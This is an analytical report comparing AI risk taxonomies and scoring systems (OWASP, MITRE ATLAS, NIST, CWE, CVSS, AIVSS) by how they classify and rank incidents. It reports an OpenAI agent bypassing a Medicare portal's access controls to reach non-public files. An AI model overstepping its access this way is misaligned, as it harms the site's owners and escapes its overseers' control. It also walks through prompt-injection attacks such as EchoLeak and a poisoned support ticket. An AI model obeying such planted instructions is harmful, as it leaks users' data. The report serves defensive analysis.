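The total counts mentions, so if ten frameworks describe biased hiring software, the repository has ten rows for it. This makes the repository a good record of what authors have written, but a row doesn't mean that anyone has demonstrated the risk. Slattery and colleagues did not rate how likely or harmful the risks were.

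A risk that appears often in the repository is not necessarily a serious one, because the count depends partly on how finely each framework divides a subject. Suppose one framework has a single entry for privacy violations, and another has eight, for medical records, location data and so on. The repository then has nine rows on privacy. If the second framework had used one broad entry, the repository would have two, but the danger to anyone's privacy would be the same.

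Counting frameworks instead of rows avoids this problem, but the frameworks aren't independent, because authors read each other's work and often start a new framework from an old one. Ten frameworks that took a risk from the same influential paper offer little more evidence than the paper itself. Authors also write about what researchers in their field know how to study and what funders and journal editors care about. A danger that appeared last month will have few mentions, even if it is serious.

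The 43 frameworks in the first version of the repository covered risks unevenly. More than 70% discussed privacy and security, 44% discussed misinformation, and only 12% discussed what the team calls pollution of the information ecosystem, in which people lose a shared sense of what is true. These percentages do not measure how dangerous each risk is. Authors may avoid the last one simply because it is much harder to define and measure.

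The figures are more useful for finding gaps. The average framework covered only 34% of the subdomains, so a company that adopted a single framework would probably miss most of them. The company could use the repository to check which subdomains its list lacks, then look for evidence on whether they matter to its products.

### Comparing the procedures

The table compares how these lists, and the three that earlier procedures produced, treat a proposed entry.

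| List | Is the admission test stated? | Can outsiders see refused proposals? | Who can appeal? | How fast does it change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM Top 10 | No | Yes, for the 2024 candidates | Anyone can object, but there is no standard to cite | Three editions since 2023 |
| MITRE, ATLAS | Yes, a minimum level of evidence | No published list | Contributors can submit more evidence | Monthly |
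| AI Incident Database | Yes, in detail | No published list | Submitters can argue with the editors | Continuously |
| NIST, AI 100-2 and AI 600-1 | In broad terms | Partly, through the docket or an information request | Anyone, while a draft is open for comment | A year or more between editions |
| Microsoft, agent failures | No | No | No public route | First version in 2025 |
| Cisco, security framework | Design principles only | No | No public route | As Cisco sees new threats |
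| OpenAI, tracked categories | Yes, five conditions | Partly, as it names some risks it does not track | No outside route | 16 months between versions |
| MIT AI Risk Repository | Yes, for source documents | Partly, by checking which frameworks it includes | Readers can suggest documents | Periodic updates |

Appeals are informal at all of these organizations, because none has an independent body that can overrule its decision. NIST must receive comments from anyone during a set period, but it does not have to accept them. At OpenAI, an internal safety group makes recommendations, the company's leaders decide, and a committee of the board oversees them. An outside scientist who thinks persuasion should return to OpenAI's list can only publish the argument, with no assurance that anyone at the company will read it.

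A clear test for including risks doesn't always come with an open process for applying it. OpenAI has one of the clearest tests, but almost no outsiders take part in applying it. OWASP lets almost anyone take part but has never defined what qualifies a risk for inclusion. OWASP could easily write such a definition, and OpenAI could publish a short explanation for each risk it rejects. Neither would have to change how it makes the final decision.

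How quickly a list can change depends partly on how much work a change creates for the people who rely on it. MITRE can add a technique every month because existing entries stay the same. If OpenAI tracks a new category, it needs new tests, thresholds and safeguards, which may delay a product. NIST's readers include people who write other standards, and they could not keep up with definitions that changed every month.

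Consistency is the best argument for NIST's slower method. A small group of authors can apply the same definitions throughout a document and include a glossary, which is difficult when hundreds of volunteers write separate entries. NIST's attack codes also don't depend on rank, so an auditor can cite NISTAML.023 without worrying that a vote will reassign the code to a different attack, as happened with OWASP's LLM07 between 2025 and 2026.

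Institutional authors are also easier to hold to account. NIST names its authors and their employers, dates its corrections and publishes its drafts before adopting them. A critic can compare two editions and ask the agency why a category was removed. When a category is dropped by a vote, nobody may know why, because hundreds of voters could have had different reasons. But accountability has limits. Everyone can see from the AI Action Plan who ordered the removal of misinformation from NIST's framework, but that does not give NIST's authors the power to keep it.

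## Where one category ends and another begins

An attack using one poisoned document can involve six of the ten categories on OWASP's 2025 list, according to IEEE's *Securing the LLM Stack* (2026), the notice for an engineering talk. In one possible attack, an attacker plants the document among the files that a company's assistant searches (data and model poisoning). The search index shows it to an employee who shouldn't have access (vector and embedding weaknesses). Hidden instructions in the document redirect the model (prompt injection). The model then uses a mail tool that its task didn't require (excessive agency) to email customer records (sensitive information disclosure), and the email includes code that the recipient's software runs unchecked (improper output handling). An analyst who had to choose one category could justify any of the six.

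### What a category describes

A taxonomy can sort events by cause, by the weakness that made them possible, by the attacker's method or by the harm. For example, an assistant might obey a hidden instruction on a web page and forward the user's emails. The cause is a deliberate attack rather than an accident. The weakness could be that the assistant can't tell instructions from data, or that it can send email without asking. The method is indirect prompt injection, in which the instruction arrives through material the model reads instead of the user's message. The harm is a leak of private data, which groups the event with leaks that involved no injection.

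A developer who wants to fix the assistant needs to know the weakness, and a tester needs to know the method. An insurer needs to know the harm, since that is mostly what it pays for.

Authors also have to decide whether an event can have more than one label. Suppose a database holds 100 leaks of sensitive information, all caused by prompt injection. If classifiers must pick one label and they pick the cause, prompt injection gets 100 incidents and sensitive information disclosure gets none. If they pick the result, the numbers are reversed. If they may use both labels, each category gets 100, and the percentages no longer add up to 100.

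The sources also differ on whether an event must involve an attacker to be included. ATLAS and NIST's taxonomy of attacks require one, while the AI Incident Database and NIST's list of generative AI risks do not.

OWASP mixes these principles in one list. Prompt injection, which Infosecurity Magazine calls a "vector", is a cause. Sensitive information disclosure is a result, and excessive agency is a weakness in how a developer set up a system. The 2026 edition includes a diagram that makes the mixture explicit. *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽* (Eric, 2026), a post on a Taiwanese technology site, describes the diagram as three rings. The outer ring holds ways into a system, the middle ring holds amplifiers that turn a small failure into a large one, and the center holds three impacts.

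The amplifiers are excessive agency, hidden context exposure, vector and embedding weaknesses, and improper output handling. The impacts are presumably sensitive information disclosure, unbounded consumption and misinformation, so the ways in would be prompt injection, supply chain and poisoning. Dashed outlines show that each amplifier can also belong to another ring. For example, excessive agency can be a way in if an attacker has compromised a tool that the agent calls.

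Before noticing the diagram, Eric had sorted the same ten entries by where a developer would put the defense. He put six under the handling of a single request, two under the life cycle of models and data, and two under resources and trust. The two schemes serve different purposes, so neither is mistaken.

Before reading the list, Eric had also written down three risks to expect. One of them, revealing too much, matched two of OWASP's entries. Sensitive information disclosure concerns what leaks and hidden context exposure concerns the source of the leak, so a password that a developer left in a system prompt falls under both.

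### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, let an attacker steal confidential information by sending an employee an email with instructions meant for the AI system. The employee didn't have to click on anything. When they later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. It would then put confidential information into a web address that the employee's software loaded automatically, sending the information to the attacker. Researchers found the flaw and reported it to Microsoft.

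Three entries on OWASP's 2026 list fit this attack. The email is a prompt injection, the result would be sensitive information disclosure, and the automatic loading is improper output handling. Invicti reports that the improper output handling entry now explicitly covers software that fetches outside resources named in a model's output. Excessive agency fits less well because an office assistant needs access to office documents to do its job.

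ATLAS handles this kind of case more easily, since a case study can list each step as a separate technique. NIST's taxonomy of attacks would record both the method, indirect prompt injection, and the attacker's goal, a breach of privacy. EchoLeak fits least well in the AI Incident Database, which could list it only as an issue, because it harmed nobody.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare Statistics Portal, a government website with data on the public health insurance scheme. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reported that the agent reached both public and non-public files. *OpenAI Agent Breached Australian Government Medicare Portal, Accessed Non-Public Data* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that it had bypassed the portal's access controls. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the government did not believe at that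 stage that the agent had accessed personal information, according to *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (SBS News, 2026).

Most security taxonomies are designed for cases where somebody attacks an AI system. In this case, the AI system broke into an ordinary website, with no obvious outside attacker behind it. ATLAS does not cover such a case unless someone was directing the agent, and NIST's taxonomy of attacks leaves it out for the same reason.

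Excessive agency is the closest entry on OWASP's LLM list, but it fits awkwardly because it covers excess agency that a developer grants, and this agent took access that nobody had given it. The agent may still have had more autonomy than it needed, but a classifier would have to know its task to judge that. If the task was to collect statistics from the web, the agent needed web access, and the failure was in how it responded when the portal blocked it.

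OWASP's list for agents has two categories that might fit. "Rogue agents" fits if the agent was pursuing its own aim. "Tool misuse" is closer if the agent was merely too persistent in carrying out its user's request, though that entry is mainly about attackers who use an agent's tools for destructive purposes. So the label depends on the agent's motive, which is much harder to establish than which files it opened.

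For the Australian government, the breach was also a failure of ordinary access control, a problem that OWASP's list for web applications has covered for years. OpenAI can therefore record the same breach as an AI failure while the government records it as a website failure.

The AI Incident Database would probably accept the Medicare breach as an incident because it was a specific event in which an identifiable AI system played a clear causal role. The editors would have to decide whether unauthorized access to government files is a harm in itself. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems were potentially compromised, so the editors would also have to decide whether to record one incident or four, and either could be reasonable.

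The labels in the table come from applying each list's definitions to the two cases. Only "agent goal hijack" is known to be the list maintainers' own choice, since contributors to OWASP's agents list used EchoLeak as an example of it.

| List | EchoLeak | Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP, LLM Top 10 (2026) | Prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, improper output handling | Excessive agency, with difficulty |
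| OWASP, Top 10 for agents | Agent goal hijack | Rogue agents or tool misuse, depending on motive |
| MITRE, ATLAS | Indirect prompt injection, followed by techniques for sending data out | No place without an attacker |
| NIST, AI 100-2 | Indirect prompt injection that compromises privacy | No place without an attacker |
| NIST, AI 600-1 | Information security, data privacy | Information security |
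| AI Incident Database | Issue, not incident | Probably one or more incidents |

A company that used only ATLAS would have a detailed description of EchoLeak but nothing on the Medicare breach, while one that relied on the incident count would have the Medicare breach but not EchoLeak. The MIT repository avoids part of this problem because it sorts separately by cause. "An AI system did it" is one of the possible causes, so the case is still included.

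Crosswalks, the tables that match entries on one list to entries on another, can help readers find related material. The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* connects 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks. But two matched entries may cover different sets of events. NIST's index divides prompt injection mostly by the attacker's goal, so converting an OWASP total into NIST's categories requires going back to the individual cases.

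### How OWASP's boundaries moved

According to Real Python, the 2026 edition kept all ten categories from 2025 and renamed one. The definitions changed more than the titles did. For example, data and model poisoning now includes tampering with fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model), and supply chain now includes misplaced trust in downloaded components.

The misinformation category began in 2023 as overreliance, which ReversingLabs described as systems or people becoming "overly dependent on LLMs without oversight". Overreliance concerned how people use a model, whereas misinformation, the name since 2025, concerns what the model produces. A company that let a chatbot approve expense claims with nobody checking would have been overreliant in 2023 even if every answer so far had been correct, but under the new name somebody would first have to find a false or unsupported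 answer.

According to Invicti, OWASP's 2025 misinformation entry was still mostly about users who trusted fluent text too much. In 2026 OWASP widened it to include false output that feeds into other software. Invicti gives the example of a coding assistant that files an urgent ticket for a nonexistent security flaw, which an engineer then spends three hours looking for. If the assistant could also change live code and did so to fix the supposed flaw, the damage would fall under both misinformation, because the model was wrong, and excessive agency, because it could act on its error.

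No single category replaced insecure plugin design. A plugin incident from 2023 might now go under excessive agency if the plugin had too many permissions, or under supply chain if another company had written it badly. If the plugin ran whatever the model wrote, improper output handling would be the best match. An analyst who wants to continue the old series of plugin incidents has to look under all three categories.

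In 2026, OWASP widened its "system prompt leakage" category and renamed it "hidden context exposure." The category now also covers descriptions of the tools a model can use, policy documents that an application retrieves for it, and anything else given to the model but hidden from the user. OWASP advises developers to assume that users can discover all of this. It treats exposure mainly as something that makes other attacks worse, with severity ranging from informational to critical.

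The 2026 edition also distinguishes between a model as a component and a model as an actor. The LLM list covers models that work as one part of an application, and the agents list covers models that can use tools, carry memory between sessions and trigger events elsewhere. Invicti reports that OWASP considers the lists complementary but neither complete. The LLM list's entries on excessive agency and unbounded consumption now refer readers to the agents list.

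This line is hard to apply. Excessive agency remains on the component list, although a model with no tools can hardly have too much agency. NTTデータ先端技術's *なぜ今、OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026を読むべきか 第2回* (2026), a column by a Japanese IT company, reports that the excessive agency entry rose to third with little new text, while the prompt injection entry on the same list gained a lot of material on agents.

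One new example in the prompt injection entry is an instruction hidden in a support ticket. The ticket's writer has few privileges, but an employee's AI assistant reads the ticket and acts with the employee's much greater privileges. It might copy a private code repository or the contents of a database. This attack could count as prompt injection or excessive agency on the LLM list, or as goal hijack on the agents list. EchoLeak already appears on the agents list, even though the attack only required Copilot to answer a question.

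### Counts that change without new events

Changes like these can alter a category's count even when nothing in the world has changed. In this invented example, an analyst gives each of 30 leaks in a database one label under the 2025 definitions and one under the 2026 definitions.

| What leaked | Incidents | 2025 label | 2026 label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records | 12 | Sensitive information disclosure | Sensitive information disclosure |
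| System prompts | 8 | System prompt leakage | Hidden context exposure |
| Tool descriptions and retrieved policies | 10 | Sensitive information disclosure | Hidden context exposure |

The 2025 labels divide 30 cases into 22 of sensitive information disclosure and 8 of system prompt leakage. The 2026 labels divide the same 30 cases into 12 of sensitive information disclosure and 18 of hidden context exposure. Because of the relabeling alone, a chart that joined the two series would show leaks of hidden material rising by 125% and overtaking other leaks, which would fall by 45%.

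Merging categories has a similar effect. If two categories with 9 incidents each become one with 18, the merged category may rank above a category with 12 that used to rank above both.

Statisticians who track causes of death face this problem whenever the international classification of diseases changes. They code the same deaths under the old and new versions to see how much of a jump in the counts comes from the definitions. People who maintain AI lists could do the same with a few hundred incidents. Permanent codes for individual events also help, because an analyst can relabel an old incident only if it is still in the database.

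### Claims of complete coverage

Some authors test a taxonomy by checking whether every known incident fits into it. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (Huwyler, 2025) fitted all 133 incidents from the AI Incident Database into nine domains: misuse, poisoning, privacy, adversarial attacks, biases, unreliable outputs, drift (a model's loss of accuracy as the world changes), supply chain, and threats to intellectual property.

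Broad categories make full coverage easy. Two categories, "an attacker was involved" and "no attacker was involved", would cover every incident but give a developer almost no information. Huwyler's misuse domain covers any use of AI for "unintended, unethical, or malicious purposes", and 81 of the 133 incidents (61%) were assigned to it. Another 36 (27%) were unreliable outputs and 7 (5%) were supply chain problems, leaving 9 incidents for the other six domains combined.

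Huwyler aims to help companies and insurers estimate financial losses, and the size of the misuse domain makes this harder. The domain includes deepfakes, disinformation campaigns, prompt injection and employees' use of unapproved AI tools, which differ so much in frequency and cost that one estimate for the whole domain would be of little use. An insurer would have to work with the 53 narrower threats inside the domains, and the coverage result doesn't show how well those fit.

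Some narrower threats also overlap. "Tainted open-source models" is listed under poisoning, but "compromised pre-trained model" is under supply chain. Model extraction appears under both adversarial attacks and intellectual property. EchoLeak could go under misuse as a prompt injection, under privacy as a leak of sensitive data, or under intellectual property as data exfiltration. The Medicare breach is harder to place, since nobody clearly misused the agent and the files came from a website, not from a model or its users.

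The test was also not independent of the taxonomy, because Huwyler used the AI Incident Database both to help prioritize threats within each domain and to validate the result. A stronger test would use incidents from another source, or from after the categories were fixed.

A more basic problem is that the paper describes its 133 incidents in two ways that can't both be right for the same sample. In the methods section, the incidents come from 2019 to 2025, and unreliable outputs and biases are the most common failures. In the results section, the incidents were reported between May 30 and November 17, 2025, misuse is by far the most common, and biases are rare. (The methods section also gives the number of narrower threats as 52, but the paper lists 53.) The percentages are therefore weak evidence about which AI failures are common, whatever the merits of the nine domains.

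Another way to test completeness is to check frameworks against a list of threats. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (Nguyen, Ndebugre and Arremsetty, 2026) scored 16 frameworks on 193 threats to systems in which several AI agents work together. The threats fall into nine categories, such as memory poisoning and data leakage. OWASP's Agentic Security Initiative scored highest overall, at 65.3%. A toolkit from the US Defense Department's AI office scored highest on the development and operation of systems. Five of the threats were not covered by any framework.

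Nguyen and colleagues also report that no framework covers most of any single category, which seems to contradict OWASP's 65.3%. The scoring scale may explain it. They used a three-point scale and expected an average of at least 2. If the lowest score is 1, a framework that ignored every threat would still get a third of the maximum. In that case, OWASP's 65.3%, an average of 1.96 out of 3, is only about 48% of the way from the lowest possible score to the highest. By the same calculation, the average of 1.231 for the worst-covered category, the unpredictability of agents' behavior, is about 12% of the way up.

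The choice of threats also affected the scores. Nguyen and colleagues used a generative AI model to propose about 1,700 candidate threats, had an agent specialist review them, and later grouped them into the 193 main items. They instructed the model to explain how each threat differed from those already documented for single AI systems, including those in NIST's publications. This was a sensible way to find new threats, but it meant NIST's documents were bound to score badly, because the procedure was designed to filter out what they already covered.

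How finely the threats are divided also affects the scores. The first group has six separate items on interfaces that hide what an agent's tools are doing, and another item on the same theme appears two groups later. A framework that never covers approval screens loses points on all of them, far more than it would lose for missing a threat with a single item. The study is therefore more useful as a list of gaps to look into than as a ranking of frameworks.

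### Whether two people would choose the same label

Coverage tests show that an incident can go somewhere in a taxonomy, but not that two people would put it in the same place. To find out, researchers can give the same incidents to two people who work separately and compare their labels. The raw percentage of matches is misleading when one category is very common, because the two will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for this:

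κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

Correcting for chance agreement matters more when most incidents fall into a few categories, as they do in Huwyler's paper. Two people assigning labels at random in the paper's proportions (61% misuse, 27% unreliable outputs and so on) would agree on about 45% of the incidents. If two real classifiers agreed on 80%, kappa would be about 0.64. With nine equally common categories, chance agreement would be only 11%, and the same 80% would give a kappa of about 0.78.

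Huwyler reports no such test, and Invicti's account of how OWASP classified incidents for its 2026 edition doesn't mention one either. OWASP did set aside 1,075 of its 7,714 records because they lacked enough detail to classify, so it at least didn't force every case into a category.

There are signs that agreement would be poor on difficult cases. For half of the AIAAIC entries they examined, Agarwal and Nene doubted whether the event was an incident at all, which is a simpler question than which of ten categories applies. Two careful people who both understood EchoLeak could still classify it differently, one as prompt injection and the other as sensitive information disclosure.

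Using a language model to assign the labels, as MIT does for its incident tracker, may make them more consistent, but the model could make the same mistake every time. Clearer instructions would help both people and models. A taxonomy's maintainers could tell classifiers to record the earliest cause and the final harm in separate fields, so both labels for EchoLeak would be correct. Where only one label is allowed, the maintainers could publish a rule for breaking ties and a few worked examples of hard cases.

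## What a severity ranking measures

Two people who label every incident the same way can still disagree about which risk is the biggest, because "top risk" can mean at least five things:

- **Frequency:** how often the harm happens.
- **Harm per event:** how bad it is when it happens, which is severity in the strict sense.
- **Expected harm:** frequency multiplied by the average harm per event.
- **Ease of exploitation:** how little skill, time or luck an attacker needs.
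- **Value of an extra hour of defense:** how much harm the next hour of work would prevent.

In this invented example, a shop runs an AI assistant for its customers and faces three risks.

| Risk | Successful attacks a year | Cost per attack | Expected cost a year | Attempts that succeed | Saved by the next hour of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers talk the assistant into refunds they aren't owed | 2,000 | $40 | $80,000 | 30% | $1,000 |
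| A hidden instruction makes it leak customer records | 2 | $100,000 | $200,000 | 60% | $200 |
| The shop installs a sabotaged model | 0.05 (one in 20 years) | $3 million | $150,000 | 5% | $3,000 |

The risks rank in a different order in each column. The leak has the highest expected cost, but another hour of work on it saves the least because nobody knows a reliable fix. Checking where a model came from takes little work, and the shop has never done it. The leak is also the easiest attack, but it happens only twice a year because few people try it.

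An insurer with thousands of clients would care most about expected cost. The shop might rank the sabotaged model first if it couldn't survive a $3 million loss. No publisher can fill in the last column for its readers, because the values depend on what each company has already done.

A published score's name may not match what it measures. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (Aydin, 2025) uses 12,180 trials to score seven ways of manipulating a model's reasoning. Its "inherent risk" formula multiplies exploitability by impact and by an adjustment for differences between models, but Aydin sets impact to 1 for all seven. The score therefore measures how often attacks succeed, regardless of the damage they do.

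The order also changes once defenses are in place. Overloading a model with information ranks first of the seven before mitigation and sixth after it. Aydin rescales the scores so that the lowest of the seven becomes 0 and the highest becomes 10. Identity confusion, in which an attacker gets the model to adopt a persona with different permissions, therefore has an inherent risk of 0, even though those attacks succeeded about 22% of the time in the median model.

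### The CWE Top 25

Every year, MITRE ranks types of software flaws from its catalog of weaknesses in the CWE Top 25. MITRE's *Twenty Years of Community-Developed Cybersecurity Weakness Knowledge* (2026) describes how it moved from setting such priorities by expert judgment toward using data. *Measurements of the Most Significant* (2021) reports that the CWE community published an equation for the ranking in fall 2019.

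MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Methodology* (2025) gives the current version:

Frequency = (count − lowest count) / (highest count − lowest count)

Severity = (average CVSS − lowest CVSS) / (highest CVSS − lowest CVSS)

Score = frequency × severity × 100

The count is the number of CVE records with that weakness as their root cause. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates the severity of a single vulnerability from 0 to 10. MITRE's *2025 "On the Cusp" Weaknesses Insights* (2025) reports that the 2025 edition used 39,080 records published between June 2024 and June 2025, and that MITRE ranked 571 weaknesses in all.

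Cross-site scripting came first. It lets an attacker run code in the browsers of a website's other visitors. Its score was 60.38, according to Agilicus' *Why we are still patching the same vulnerabilities*, a security vendor's blog post. Cross-site scripting is also the most common weakness, so its frequency term is 1 and its severity term must be about 0.60:

1 × 0.6038 × 100 = 60.38

A weakness with the highest possible severity term would need about 60% as many records as cross-site scripting to match its first-place score. SQL injection ranked second, with a score of 28.72. Helme (2026), who runs a web security service, counted 7,303 vulnerabilities for cross-site scripting and 3,758 for SQL injection, a ratio of 1.9. The ratio of their scores is 2.1. Helme's tally doesn't match MITRE's exactly, but the gap between first and second place seems to come almost entirely from frequency.

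Because the formula multiplies two rescaled numbers, the rarest weakness scores zero even if it is catastrophic. MITRE intends rare weaknesses to score low because it doesn't want to highlight mistakes that developers aren't making. That makes sense for a list meant to change how people write code, but it would be a poor way to rank AI risks if the worst ones have hardly happened yet.

The counts depend on labels, too. MITRE asked 281 organizations to recheck 9,468 records whose labels looked vague or wrong, and got answers on 2,459 of them. In 2025 it also stopped converting specific labels into broader ones. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), CWE-269, improper privilege management, had 219 records under the new method and would have had 633 under the old one. The higher count would probably have kept it in the Top 25.

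### Reported flaws and exploited flaws

A CVE record shows that someone found a flaw, whether or not anyone attacked it. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, keeps a separate catalog of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV). MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* applied the same formula to 182 records from that catalog and got a very different order.

| Weakness | Rank among all reported flaws | Rank among exploited flaws |
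|---|---|---|
| Cross-site scripting | 1 | 10 |
| SQL injection | 2 | Not in the top 10 |
| Cross-site request forgery | 3 | Not in the top 10 |
| Use after free (a memory error) | 7 | 2 |
| Operating system command injection | 9 | 1 |
| Missing authentication for a critical function | 21 | 4 |

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) lists 7 exploited vulnerabilities for cross-site scripting and 20 for command injection, in which an attacker makes a program run commands on its host computer. Those are roughly one in 1,000 of Helme's total for cross-site scripting and one in 40 of the total for command injection. Seven of the 25 weaknesses had no known exploited vulnerabilities. On a CWE mailing list, Joe (2025) asked MITRE to explain why those seven were included.

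The formula behind the CWE Top 25 has no term for exploitation, but readers could easily think it does. *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025), CISA's announcement, presents the list as the most critical weaknesses "adversaries exploit". *The CWE Top 25*, a guide from the vendor Xygeni, wrongly says that appearances in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog count toward the score.

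The exploited list also has biases. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker tricks a logged-in user into sending a valid request to a site. MITRE notes that part of this attack happens outside the defender's network, so monitoring may miss it. If no attacks are recorded, criminals may not be using this method, or their attacks may be going unnoticed.

CISA now favors evidence of real risk over lists of everything reported. In directive BOD 26-04, it told federal agencies to prioritize vulnerabilities by that evidence, and it planned to stop publishing its weekly vulnerability bulletin on September 28 (Kovacs, 2026, *CISA Retires Weekly Vulnerability Bulletin in Risk-Based Pivot*).

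### OWASP's web list

OWASP measures frequency differently in its Top 10 for web applications. Companies that test software contribute their results, and OWASP calculates each weakness's incidence rate, the share of tested applications in which it appeared at least once. If testers examine 100 applications and find a weakness a total of 500 times in 5 of them, its incidence rate is 5%. A weakness that appears once in each of 40 applications has a rate of 40%, although testers found it far fewer times.

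Unlike a CVE count, an incidence rate is divided by the number of applications tested, so it comes closer to the chance that a given application has the problem. But the tested applications aren't a random sample, and automated tests find some weaknesses better than others.

The 2025 edition also drew on more than 175,000 CVE records, according to Xygeni. OWASP then used a survey of practitioners to promote or highlight two categories. The survey can add problems that tests rarely catch, such as a failure to log attacks, but it means that the ten ranks aren't all based on the same measure. If one category is third because of test data and another is fourth because practitioners worry about it, the two ranks don't show which is more common or more harmful.

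### What CVSS leaves out for AI

The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, a US nonprofit, owns CVSS, which was built for individual flaws in ordinary software. An assessor records how an attacker could reach a flaw and how much the attack would damage the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. Version 4.0 separates damage to the vulnerable system from damage to others connected to it. The base score measures severity and doesn't depend on how often anyone attacks the flaw.

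CVSS fits AI models poorly. An ordinary exploit usually either works or doesn't, but an attack on a model may work only some of the time, as the poisoned email in Microsoft's test did. CVSS has no field for a success rate. The damage also depends on what the model can reach. A prompt injection that makes a chatbot rude could move money if it hit an agent with access to a bank account.

Harmful content is harder still to score. If a model explains how to make a weapon, no data is leaked and every system keeps working, so all three kinds of damage in CVSS may be scored as zero. Intigriti, a company that runs bug bounty programs, argues that CVSS still suits many AI security findings but not AI safety findings, which it thinks have to be scored differently for each customer.

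Developers have begun to build separate scales for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Anthropic published an early draft of a severity framework when it redeployed its Claude Fable 5 model. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) dates the announcement to June 30. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed a scale that grades a jailbreak by the capability an attacker gains, how broadly it works and how easy it is to deploy (Ferreira, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, 2026). Grading the attacker's gain avoids the problem with the weapon example, because the jailbreak can score highly even though the model's own systems are unharmed.

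### Scoring an agent with AIVSS

OWASP has a project for scoring vulnerabilities in AI agents, the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS). It was still at version 0.8 in mid-2026, according to Spektion (2026), a security vendor. The score starts from CVSS 4.0 and adds an "uplift" for what the agent can do:

Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of ten factors / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

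An assessor gives each of the ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1. The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or absent defenses, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

OWASP's own illustration is an SQL injection flaw with a CVSS score of 8.0, in an agent that reads a database and can email the contents to a competitor by itself. OWASP's rubric might give these values for such an agent, if it takes requests in plain language and works alone:

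| Factor | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 1 | It sends emails without approval |
| Tools | 1 | It has broad access to the database and to email |
| Language | 1 | Plain-language requests directly trigger its actions |
| Context | 0.5 | It uses a few signals about its surroundings |
| Non-determinism | 0.5 | Its behavior varies within strict limits |
| Opacity | 0.5 | Its logs are incomplete |
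| Persistence | 0.5 | It remembers only the current session |
| Identity | 0 | It always uses the same account |
| Multi-agent interaction | 0 | It works alone |
| Self-modification | 0 | It can't change its own setup |

The factors add up to 5. With the default threat multiplier of 0.97 and no effective defenses, the calculation is:

Uplift = (10 − 8.0) × 0.5 × 0.97 = 0.97

AIVSS = (8.0 + 0.97) × 1 = 8.97, which rounds to 9.0

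Scores of 9.0 and above are "critical" and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are "high", so the agent has moved the flaw up a band, but only just. If the assessor had judged the logs complete, the factors would have added up to 4.5 and the score would have been 8.9. Two careful assessors could easily disagree by half a point on one factor.

The uplift is a fraction of the gap between the CVSS score and 10, so it is largest for flaws with low CVSS scores. In OWASP's example, a flaw's score rises from 2.1 to 7.1. The same agent capabilities would add only about 0.6 to a score of 9.0. For the lower-scored flaw, OWASP advises restricting the agent instead of concentrating on a patch, since most of the danger comes from what the agent is allowed to do.

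There is little evidence for the weights. All ten factors count equally, so the ability to act without approval adds as much to the score as incomplete traceability at its worst. OWASP justifies the 0.97 by arguing that attackers can quickly turn a published demonstration into a real attack, because many exploits are written in ordinary language and other AI systems can automate the work. This argument is plausible but doesn't show that the figure should be 0.97 rather than 0.8.

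OWASP calls the 0.67 a "provisional anchor" that its contributors agreed on, and plans to calibrate it with reports from users. Scores can't exceed 10 before mitigation, so once an assessor rates the defenses as strong, the score can't exceed 6.7, which is only "medium". An assessor who overrates the defenses could therefore lower even the worst flaw by two severity bands.

The document also warns against averaging AIVSS scores. The scores rank flaws, but going from 5 to 6 may not add as much harm as going from 9 to 10. CVSS scores arguably have the same limitation, yet the CWE Top 25 averages them for its severity term. OWASP recommends treating all scores within a band as equivalent. That rule groups 7.0 with 8.9 but separates 8.9 from 9.0, which is convenient for deciding what to fix but doesn't describe the risks very well.

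### Asking experts for an order

AIVSS includes a list of ten agent risks in descending order of "expert-assessed severity". OWASP therefore has two expert-made lists of agent risks, this one and the Top 10 for agents it published in December 2025, and they differ sharply. The table pairs categories with similar names from the two lists.

| Risk | Top 10 for agents | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijack or manipulation | 1 | 10 |
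| Tool misuse | 2 | 1 |
| Supply chain | 4 | 8 |
| Memory and context manipulation | 6 | 6 |
| Cascading failures | 8 | 3 |

Some of the disagreement may come from different category boundaries. AIVSS counts hidden prompts in a tool's description as tool misuse, while the other list might treat them as goal hijack. The experts may also have ranked risks by different measures. Cascading failures could be very damaging but rare, so they might rank higher on a list ordered by severity than on one that also considers frequency.

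Experts can help most where records are thin, if the organizers ask them to rate likelihood and severity separately. A single question about the "top risk" leaves each expert to pick one of the five meanings. The organizers also need to report who answered and how much the answers varied. If every expert ranks one risk fifth, while half rank another risk first and half rank it ninth, both risks have an average rank of five, but the experts agree about only one of them. AIVSS has an appendix on a survey of its contributors, who chose to work on a scoring system for agents and may worry about agents more than other security specialists do.

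### Lists without a ranking

MITRE, NIST and the AI Incident Database's editors don't rank their entries overall, partly because of what the lists are for. Testers use MITRE's ATLAS to find methods to try, and the AI Incident Database documents events, many of which are still only allegations. MITRE grades its techniques only by the evidence for them.

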